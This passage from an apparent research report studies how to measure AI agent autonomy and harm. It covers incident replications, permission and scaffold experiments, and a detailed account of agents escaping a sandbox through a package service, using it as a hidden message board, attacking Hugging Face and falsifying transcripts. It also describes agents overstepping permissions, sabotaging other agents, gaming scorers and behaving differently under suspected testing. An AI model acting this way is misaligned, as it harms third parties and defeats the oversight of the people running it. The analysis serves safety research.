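To test the three measures, researchers would need to choose a group of deployments before knowing which will go wrong, and follow them all. For each session they would record the model and scaffold versions, the credentials the agent could access, every consequential action, and whether someone could have restored the earlier state. They would also need to record the time of each human checkpoint and what the person saw, because an average can hide a long unsupervised stretch.

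Harm has to be defined independently of the measures being tested. METR, for example, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades their severity by the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. These grades are a sensible way to assess misbehaviour, but they can't be used to test whether oversight predicts severity, because oversight is already part of the grade. Financial cost and recovery time, recorded separately from how often harm occurs, would be better outcomes for that test.

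Such a study would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If one type of deployment caused harm in 1 session in 1,000 and another in 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 sessions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic has analysed several hundred thousand Claude Code sessions for its usage studies, so a large provider could run a study of this size.

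A cheaper option is a case-control study, which epidemiologists use for rare diseases. Researchers collect harmful sessions and compare them with a random sample of uneventful ones from the same provider. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful sessions used live credentials, compared with 80 of 400 uneventful ones. The odds ratio is then:

(60 / 40) / (80 / 320) = 6

When harm is rare, this means sessions with live credentials are about six times as likely to end in harm as sessions without them. The method doesn't need every session's log, but it needs uneventful sessions, which public catalogues leave out. It can't show that the credentials caused the harm, because people may use them for riskier work.

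Researchers would then have to record their predictions in advance and check them against later sessions, because a measure chosen to fit past accidents may fail on new ones. They would also need the providers' cooperation. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. Testing predictions would require similar access to thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

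## Which change lowers harm when the rest is held fixed?

To find out whether live credentials cause harm or merely accompany it, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 reported incidents, using the Replit deletion as their running example.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

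In response, Replit began separating development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risking live code. SaaStr also complained that the agent had no access to Replit's own documentation on backups. Any of these gaps might have mattered, but Replit addressed several at once, so we can't tell from its response which one did.

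Wang and colleagues tested the shared database on its own. They treat an incident report as a causal claim: an agent given a certain task does harm more often when a certain hazard is present. The size of the effect for a given model is

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

In the Replit reconstruction, the hazard is a test suite that shares the live database. The matched control is identical except that it lacks this hazard. One program compares the two versions to confirm that nothing else differs, and another checks after each session whether the records still exist.

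Harm occurred in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the controls, a difference of about 50 percentage points. That figure averages over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna didn't wipe the records in any of its six main sessions, or in 60 more that Wang and colleagues ran to check, so its true rate in this setup is probably below 6%. GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the harm must therefore have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

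Separating the databases protected the records from every model. Switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5.6-luna while keeping the database shared would have worked nearly as well in this case. Either change can prevent the same accident, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model or the shared database was the real cause.

### What explains the variation in harm

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of the 96 incidents, and each of the five models ran every condition at least three times. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions and in at most 1% of the control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions.

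The difference between incident and control was statistically significant in 32 of the 108 replications. In another 23, the models did some harm, but too rarely for the difference to be significant. In 51, none of the five models did any harm. The remaining two had no usable control.

Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variance in harm rate, root causes for 18%, and the choice of model for only 2%. The 18% is presumably part of the 75%, since every replication has a root cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that the environment and the task matter much more than the choice of model in determining whether the harm happens again.

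The 75% covers everything that changes from one replication to the next. Each replication has its own task, data, tools, system prompt, hazard and permissions, and these all change together, so the analysis can't isolate how much of the 75% is due to permissions.

Although the model accounts for only 2% of the variance, a company choosing between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna would still care about the difference between them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 33% of incident sessions, nearly twice GPT-5.6-luna's 18%. The model's share of the variance is small because the replications differ so much more. All five models did harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51.

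A share of variance also depends on which models are compared. These five were all current in 2026, so they probably differ less than models from a longer period would, just as this year's best models differ less on coding benchmarks than models from the past three years do.

### Swapping the model

Wang and colleagues took the 51 replications in which none of the five models did harm and reran them in the same setup with older or weaker models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. These models reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 replications. In one, Llama-3.1-8B repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000. The model's share of the variance would very likely have been larger if the original comparison had included such models.

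The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. The comparison leaves out 30 replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error, so it covers little more than half of the set.

Models differed most when an attacker or some other untrusted source had put instructions in what the agent read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in none of its 138 such sessions, the two GPT models in 7% and 9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. The choice of model therefore matters a lot for safety when an agent reads email from strangers. It matters less when an agent installs add-ons from untrusted suppliers, because every model did harm in about half of those sessions or more.

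These results suggest that newer models do less harm when the task and access stay the same, which usage data could not establish. But greater capability doesn't reliably explain this. GPT-5.6-sol, the stronger of the two GPT models, did harm in 25% of incident sessions, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran 286 tasks with four models in three scaffolds, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and deliberately left forbidden actions technically possible. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, scaffold and effort, the share of tasks completed was uncorrelated with how often the agent overstepped. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to the rate of overstepping (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks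 and overstepped more than any other model.

Zhang and colleagues count some harmless acts as overstepping, such as an unrequested reaction to the user's own code submission. But agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action would do direct harm, so the result is still relevant to harm.

### Products, frameworks and warnings

Wang and colleagues tested whether commercial scaffolds are safer than a plain loop by running ten replications of destructive actions in Codex, with GPT-5.6-sol, and in Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both products ran unattended with approval prompts off, and each did harm in 3 of 30 sessions. In the researchers' own plain loop, the same models did harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions, respectively.

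All the harm in the products came from one replication, in which the agent reorganises documents stored in iCloud. The files on the computer are empty placeholders, so an agent that copies them and deletes the originals destroys the documents. Both products did this every time, despite their polished scaffolds. The newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, no longer made this mistake in the plain loop.

The match between the products and the loop is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of the ten replications produced no harm with either, so there was little harm for a better scaffold to prevent. The test also switched off the approval prompts, which many users would keep. The results show that the products' prompts, tools and stopping rules added little protection on these tasks, but not how safe the products are in normal use.

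Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold had only a small effect. The rate of overstepping ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across their three scaffolds, compared with 15.4% to 23.7% across the four models. The scaffold mattered more for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in about 14% of runs in two scaffolds and 18.9% in the third.

Two studies of coding agents, by contrast, suggest that the framework matters more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an unauthorised action in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source framework that tends to ask before continuing. In *SNARE*, a follow-up with four frameworks and five models, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attributed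 56% of the variation to the framework, 21% to the model and 23% to particular pairings of the two.

In the follow-up, however, OpenHands was the worst framework instead of the best. Its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8%, compared with 19.6% for Claude Code. One likely reason is that the follow-up defined overreach more broadly. The first study looked for specific forbidden actions, while the second also counted any file the agent added or deleted without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. The second study also concentrated its runs on the scenarios that most often caused trouble. A framework that leaves working files behind would score well under the first definition and badly under the second. The 56% is therefore an unreliable measure of how much frameworks affect harm.

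Differences in permissions may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave every scaffold the same business tools and left access open, and Wang and colleagues turned off approvals in both products. In their first study, Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its practice of asking before it continues. As this report uses the terms, that practice belongs partly to permissions, so a comparison of whole frameworks attributes to the scaffold an effect that some of its settings would have in any scaffold.

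One change to the scaffold did have a large effect. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications it most often got wrong and added a note after every tool output. In the Replit case, the note warned that the tests drop the production database.

| Change | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
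| The user's rule restated in the request | 67% to 80% |
| Note giving the fact but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Note giving the hazard and its consequence | 2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 62% |

The neutral note shows that the extra text alone was not responsible. Restating the rule failed, which suggests that the agents remembered what the user wanted but didn't realise that the next step would violate it. Transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash support this. In 64 of their 164 harmful sessions, the agent had read output that revealed the hazard but didn't name the hazard before acting.

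A warning can only describe a hazard that somebody knows about. A developer who knows that the tests wipe the live database should change the tests. Warnings are more useful for recurring hazards that software can detect, such as empty placeholder files.

Models also differ in how they respond to a warning. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions back to the moment before the harm, changed one element and let the same model choose again. In 22 of 49 DeepSeek sessions and 15 of 49 Gemini sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step even when the last thing it had read described the hazard. This happened in only 5 of the 110 sessions with the other three models.

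### Confirmation and automatic checks

Wang and colleagues also added defences to 62 of the replications. Tool-layer checks include lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps. Data-flow tracking traces where information came from and limits where the agent can send it. For 25 replications, the researchers wrote a second version adapted to get past the defence. The table combines results from the five models.

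| Defence | Sessions with harm | With the adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Limits outside the model reduced harm more than instructions to the model did, particularly for Gemini and DeepSeek, which account for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions in the first row. This is the study's best evidence for permissions. But the defences came from the incident reports or from the vendor's later fix, so their designers already knew what had gone wrong. A company protecting itself against an accident that hasn't happened yet would do worse. The rows also cover different replications, so small differences between them mean little.

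Confirmation can prevent useful work as well as harm. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks when a simulated user had to confirm its actions, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Wang and colleagues think the model stopped at the confirmation or the user refused a step the task needed. The model completed 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without, though again on a different mix of tasks, so the drop may be specific to GPT-5.6-luna.

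The simulated user approved only what the task called for and never got tired or distracted. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If real users did no better, confirmation would lower a harm rate of 25% only to about 22%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Even an attentive person might have approved the command that wiped the Replit records, because it looked like an ordinary request to run the tests.

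Zhang and colleagues found that agents that chose to consult a simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't establish that asking reduces overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask, and a model that asks more may be more cautious in other ways.

Automatic approvers have a different weakness. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions that Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code proposed on 128 maintenance tasks. In the original runs, the products' permission checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions to the checkers, changing one thing at a time.

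A stronger checker model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model returned a refusal instead of a verdict at the second stage of checking, which the product treats as a block. Adding a sentence that stated the limits of the task did help. For example, a request to delete old experiment files didn't specify whose, and the added sentence restricted it to the user's own.

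Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Adding the sentence cut the share of these 132 that the checkers wrongly approved from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

The high miss rates were therefore largely due to missing information. They aren't comparable with the 11% that Claude Code's classifier missed in Anthropic's test, where the planted commands were obviously dangerous. The improvement is a best case, because Yang and colleagues derived the added sentences from the answer key they used to label the actions, while a real user would have to think of the restrictions without it.

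Stating a rule worked here but did little in Wang and colleagues' replications, probably because the agents lacked different information. Yang and colleagues' agents didn't know the limits of the task, and neither did the agents in *The Missing Boundary* whose summaries had dropped the rules. The agent in the Replit reconstruction knew about the freeze but not about the shared database.

### Varying the model and the permissions together

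None of these experiments tests every model with every set of permissions. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, comes closest. In each of 128 scenarios, a model reads a document or message containing a malicious instruction and then requests an action. Hagverdiyev saved that request and submitted it unchanged to the same service, once under a broad credential and again under credentials that covered only the actions and resources the task needed. Because the request was identical each time, any difference in the result came from the permissions.

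With broad credentials, harm ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. With narrow credentials, it was zero for all five models. Replacing Llama with Qwen would have lowered harm by 29 percentage points under broad credentials but made no difference under narrow ones. Narrowing the credentials would have lowered it by 38 points for Llama but only 9 for Qwen. The model's effect depends on the permissions, and vice versa, so a single percentage for either would be misleading.

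The zeros follow almost directly from the setup. Hagverdiyev counted a request as harmful if it was outside the task and the service carried it out, and the narrow credentials blocked everything outside the task. The experiment confirms that the blocking worked and never refused a legitimate request, but it doesn't show that companies can write such precise permissions for every task. The models were also small enough to run on a local computer, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap between them may differ in size from the gap between models that companies use for serious work.

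Kanchi (2026) argues in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that permissions this narrow are unrealistic, because companies grant access by role while assignments can change every hour. Kanchi therefore kept permissions broad in an experiment where two agents each prepared a software release and shared a limited pool of machines. The permissions let each agent cancel the other's jobs, but each was assigned only its own. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain.

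The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Conditions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed (all four versions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, gain not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, gain stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, gain not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, gain stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

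The tool for interfering was available in every condition, so the permissions never changed. Changing the description of the situation, which the scaffold partly provides, took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from never interfering to always interfering. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in agents that lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 such agents posted requests on it. None posted when the file listed something else, although the board was still running.

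Changing the model mattered just as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 interfered in none of 100 episodes under conditions where earlier models interfered about 90% of the time. Narrower permissions would therefore not have prevented any interference by these two models in this test.

Kanchi then enforced the assignments in a second setting, where two agents handle security incidents and compete for a limited slot. Software that blocked any action on the other agent's incident stopped all the interference. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in 40 episodes to at most one. Some harm was still possible, because an agent could delay the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit.

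## Can an agent exceed the permissions it was given?

Narrow credentials stopped all the harm in Hagverdiyev's experiment, but the models there made a single request and never looked for a way around a refusal. A capable and persistent agent might look for one. This is the main objection to measuring autonomy by permissions, since harm depends on what the agent can reach, which can be more than its permissions allow. The PocketOS agent exceeded its permissions without any special skill, by using a token it found in an unrelated file. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke through controls the company had built to contain them.

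### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but all the agents could install software through a shared internal package service.

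Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them used the package service as a message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

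The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Over the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

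An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate.

OpenAI blames four tendencies in the models. They cheated to get a better score, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted one another's goals. The impossible tasks were the result of an oversight, since some of the benchmark's flaws can't be exploited at all. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates how much more likely an unsolved task was to come up than any other:

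(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this ratio may come from unsolved tasks keeping agents running for longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online. METR's researchers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they could already produce the flags by other means. The agents expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not raise their scores.

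Most agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, according to the web version of Redwood Research's report (2026). A few refused, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

These counts are approximate. METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, though the researchers say the text notes any removal important to their conclusions.

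### Three ways to go beyond what was authorised

Some of the agents' activity needed no break-in. In May, during earlier training runs, agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them to leave notes for one another in the package service. The credentials allowed them to write files, but nobody had expected them to use the files as messages. In June and July, however, agents defeated controls that were supposed to stop them.

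Anthropic has investigated two other sets of incidents, both from cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers agents that had internet access nobody meant to give them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had enabled internet access on purpose.

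| Case | Intended internet access | Actual internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | None | Open, after agents defeated the controls | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Four incidents with Claude models | None, and the model was told so | Open, because of a misconfiguration | Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems |
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Open | Open | In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations |

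A list of the agent's permissions would have been wrong about internet access in the first two cases. The list would have been right in the AISI test, but the agent used its access for something the tester hadn't approved. Each case needs a different remedy. Better isolation would have helped at OpenAI, and a simple check of the connection would have revealed the misconfiguration. AISI has narrowed the agent's permissions by no longer enabling internet access by default in these tests.

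Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found the same four, with no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million isn't the harm rate for agents with an open connection, because most of those transcripts probably came from agents without one. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found three incidents in that search, or about one in 47,000, but overlooked the transcripts that contained the fourth.

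### The chance of trying times the chance of succeeding

Bouke separates how often an agent attempts something out of scope from how often the environment lets the attempt succeed. An agent's run is a series of attempts. Each attempt can end the run by completing the task as approved, by stopping safely (for example, by reporting that the task is impossible) or by causing an effect outside the approved scope. Otherwise the run continues, including after the environment blocks an out-of-scope attempt. The chance of an out-of-scope effect at a given attempt is

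e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that it succeeds if it tries.

Bouke illustrates this with an experiment from Yu, Carroll and Bentley's *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They asked models to transfer money in a simulated bank that prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. When the task required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs, and the transfer went through in 41%. On Bouke's reading, a is 0.82 and e is 0.41, so b is 0.41 / 0.82 = 0.5.

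The data don't really support that value of b. Bouke describes both rates as coming from the same runs, but Yu and colleagues measured attempts in a version of the bank that blocked prohibited transfers and effects in a version that allowed them. In the permissive version, nearly every attempt should have succeeded. The paper had 50 runs in each version but gives 100 as the total for this comparison. If 41 runs in each version broke the rules, there would be 82 violations in 100 runs, and 41 of those violations would have gone through. The 0.5 would then mean only that the researchers blocked prohibited transfers in half of the runs.

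An experiment by Ivanov, which Bouke also cites, illustrates this better. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, so b was about 13%. Someone who counted only the successes would conclude that the agent broke the rules in 12% of runs, although it tried to in 92%.

Both experiments give rates for whole runs, and risk grows with each attempt. If nothing else ends the run, the chance of at least one out-of-scope effect in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − e)ᴷ, where e is the chance in a single attempt. If each of Llama's runs is treated as a single attempt with e = 0.41, the chance is 65% after two attempts and 93% after five.

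Most agents are far less likely to overstep at any one attempt, but they may make hundreds of attempts. The chance that they stop safely then becomes important. If the chances stay constant, Bouke's formula for an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

where h is the combined chance, at each attempt, that the run ends in any of these ways. Suppose the task is impossible, so the agent can't complete it as approved. At each attempt, it has a 2% chance of trying something out of scope, which succeeds half the time, so e is 1%.

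| Situation | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never stops safely | 10% | 63% |
| The environment lets half as many attempts succeed | 5% | 39% |
| The agent has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt | 8% | 20% |
| Both changes | 4% | 11% |

The tighter environment lowers the risk more than safe stopping over 10 attempts, but less over 100. Without safe stopping, an out-of-scope effect eventually becomes certain in this example, however small its chance at each attempt, whereas with safe stopping the risk never exceeds e / h, which is 20%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had very long runs and, according to OpenAI, rarely gave up, so they were close to the worst case in the table.

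The chance that an agent will get out also rises with the number of agents. If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The agents at OpenAI weren't independent, since one that found a way out or a working credential could post it for the others. Bouke warns that sharing can change each agent's chance of getting out, so this calculation may greatly underestimate the risk for agents that communicate.

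### Why the two factors aren't "model" and "permissions"

What an agent tries depends partly on its surroundings, and whether it succeeds depends partly on which attempt it chooses. Bouke therefore rejects treating a as a property of the model and b as a property of its permissions.

OpenAI's tests show that an agent's scaffold and system prompt can greatly change what it tries to do. After the incident, the company measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt, the same model's rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its rate in the test setup. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the drop came from the prompt. This is one of the largest reported effects of a scaffold on harmful behaviour, but the figure comes from the company whose agents caused the damage, and its phrase "can fall" may describe the best case.

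An impossible task can also make an agent more likely to overstep. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Bouke also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. When GPT-5 could flag a task for human review, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. That option is part of the scaffold, and adding it didn't require a different model.

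An agent also needs a safe exit that works. During one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Someone who saw only that the run continued would wrongly conclude that the model was unwilling to stop.

More reasoning may increase harm mainly when agents have no legitimate way to complete a task but can use a forbidden one. Bouke reads from a chart in OpenAI's report that almost no agents joined the message board at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings, while about 7% did at the highest. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, more effort made no difference to how often agents overstepped. Another experiment also conflicts with OpenAI's chart, and Bouke suggests this is because its agents could complete their tasks legitimately and the scaffold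 blocked the prohibited tools.

The chance of success, b, depends on the model as well as the environment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, which would probably have contained a model that couldn't find new flaws in the package service. So b can be near zero for one model and much higher for its successor, even with the same sandbox and the same permissions.

### What the 22 public incidents can show

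Bouke also audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent caused or attempted an effect outside its approved scope. Each had a report from a primary source, such as the developer or a government institute. In 20, the agent caused such an effect. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. In 19 incidents, Bouke found open network access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

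At least one of the 19 incidents doesn't fit the description, because AISI gave the agent internet access deliberately in its test. Unintended network access is still by far the most common condition in the audit. In 13 incidents, the report also states that the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help.

Neither 20 of 22 nor 19 of 22 is an estimate of b, because developers usually write a report when something got out and seldom mention attempts that the environment blocked. The reports could be identical for an agent that succeeded on its first try and one that succeeded on its thousandth. Research tests are only slightly better. Of 102 evaluations that Bouke examined, 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and none published everything needed to estimate the full model.

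The audit also covers a narrow set of situations. Only one of its incidents, the Replit deletion, happened in ordinary deployment. Nearly all the others come from developers' tests and training, often with safeguards switched off and tasks that involved hacking. The much larger ROGUE-AI catalogue consists mostly of incidents in which agents used access they already had. For a company that uses a coding agent on ordinary work, a credential with too much access is probably still a more common danger than an agent that defeats a sandbox.

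### How much the model matters

One of Anthropic's tests compared models in the same deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Mythos 5.2 overstepped less even though it was more capable. It rediscovered 89.6% of the known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) also judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the comparison with Fable 5.1 reflects the model's abilities. A developer can evidently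 make a model more capable while also making it overstep less often.

With its 3.1% rate, Mythos 5.2 would still have a 27% chance of overstepping at least once in ten independent scenarios like these, compared with over 99% for Mythos 5. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, it could overstep more often in real use.

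The models differed much more here than in Wang and colleagues' study, where the choice of model explained only 2% of the variation in harm. The environments in that study varied enormously, while Anthropic's test used one sandbox, so the model accounts for most of the difference in its results. The sandbox also had weaknesses the models could exploit, and all three would have scored zero in a sandbox with no way out.

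Models also differ in what they do after getting out. In three incidents that Bouke lists, Google's Gemini reached a real company's systems during a test and stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox during an outside partner's test, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

### Inside four AI companies

METR had considered whether agents could escape control before the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could launch a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without anyone's knowledge or approval. The report sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Motive is close to Bouke's a, while means and opportunity together determine b.

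As summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the conclusion was that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Permissions were not a major obstacle. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, none of the four companies strictly limited all its agents' permissions or required people to review the agents' work, although one gave agents separate logins with tailored access.

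The models' lack of skill offered more protection. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found broad permissions, computing jobs that nobody monitored and monitors that were easy to fool. But 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes him as also finding the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. This supports using capability to measure the worst outcomes, but the protection can be temporary. By July, lack of skill was no longer holding back agents at OpenAI, which operated inside another company's systems for days. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the OpenAI agents used a newer model and were pursuing a higher test score.

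After the intrusion, researchers at METR and Redwood argued that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI's response is consistent with this, since it is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents, as well as building stricter sandboxes.

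### How to measure reach

A measure of an agent's reach would start with its list of permissions and add everything those permissions let it get to. It would include every credential the agent can read, whether or not anyone intended the agent to have it, and everything each connected service can do. OpenAI's agents were allowed to install software but had no internet access. The package service did have access, and because it was flawed, the agents could reach the internet through it. The measure would also include any place where agents can leave something for others to find, because it lets them combine what they discover.

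This map doesn't show which barriers will hold, so somebody has to test them with the model that will be used. The test should match the real deployment in the number of agents, the length of their runs and the scaffold, and it should include some tasks that can't be completed. A time horizon can't replace this test because it measures whether a model finishes its assigned tasks, not whether it can get past a barrier. Testers should record blocked attempts separately from successful ones. If an agent made 200 out-of-scope attempts and the environment blocked them all, it didn't exceed its permissions in the test, but it would probably use any gap that opened later. An agent that made no attempts is safer, even though neither agent caused harm.

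Effective autonomy covers only what an agent can change before a person can stop it, so a measure of it has to include how soon somebody would act. At OpenAI, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the company took the package service offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible hadn't understood how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed on 7 July. In Bouke's model, a monitor reduces the risk only if it ends the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

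Any estimate of reach will be least certain for the most capable models, because they may find flaws that nobody knew about when the estimate was made. For the small models in Hagverdiyev's experiment, permissions and reach were probably almost the same. If a model can discover new flaws, a cautious estimate would include every system physically connected to the sandbox. That will often greatly overstate what the agent will do, but it gives the company a list of the systems where a failed barrier would matter most.
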